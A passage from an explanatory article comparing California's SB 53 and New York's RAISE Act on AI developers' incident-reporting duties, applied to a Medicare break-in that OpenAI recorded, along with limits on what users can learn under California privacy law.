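Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose some of this knowledge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. A 15-day limit would have required it to report the break-in by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it wrote to Australia, and a 72-hour limit by 15 August.

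However, the break-in probably would not have counted under the California law, which mostly defines critical incidents by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. Any report would have gone to officials in California, who have no duty to the Australian government. The deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

SB 53 covers models that the public has never seen, because large developers must send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, and companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish. Officials therefore learn more from the law than users do. The law would not have required Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the small bank which kind of cryptography to replace.

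Neither law covers what providers know about their users. A separate California privacy law gives residents the right to find out what personal information a company has collected about them and have it deleted. A tenant there can use it to see what her chatbot's provider has on file about her finances, but she won't learn from the file whether any of that information affected the advice she got.
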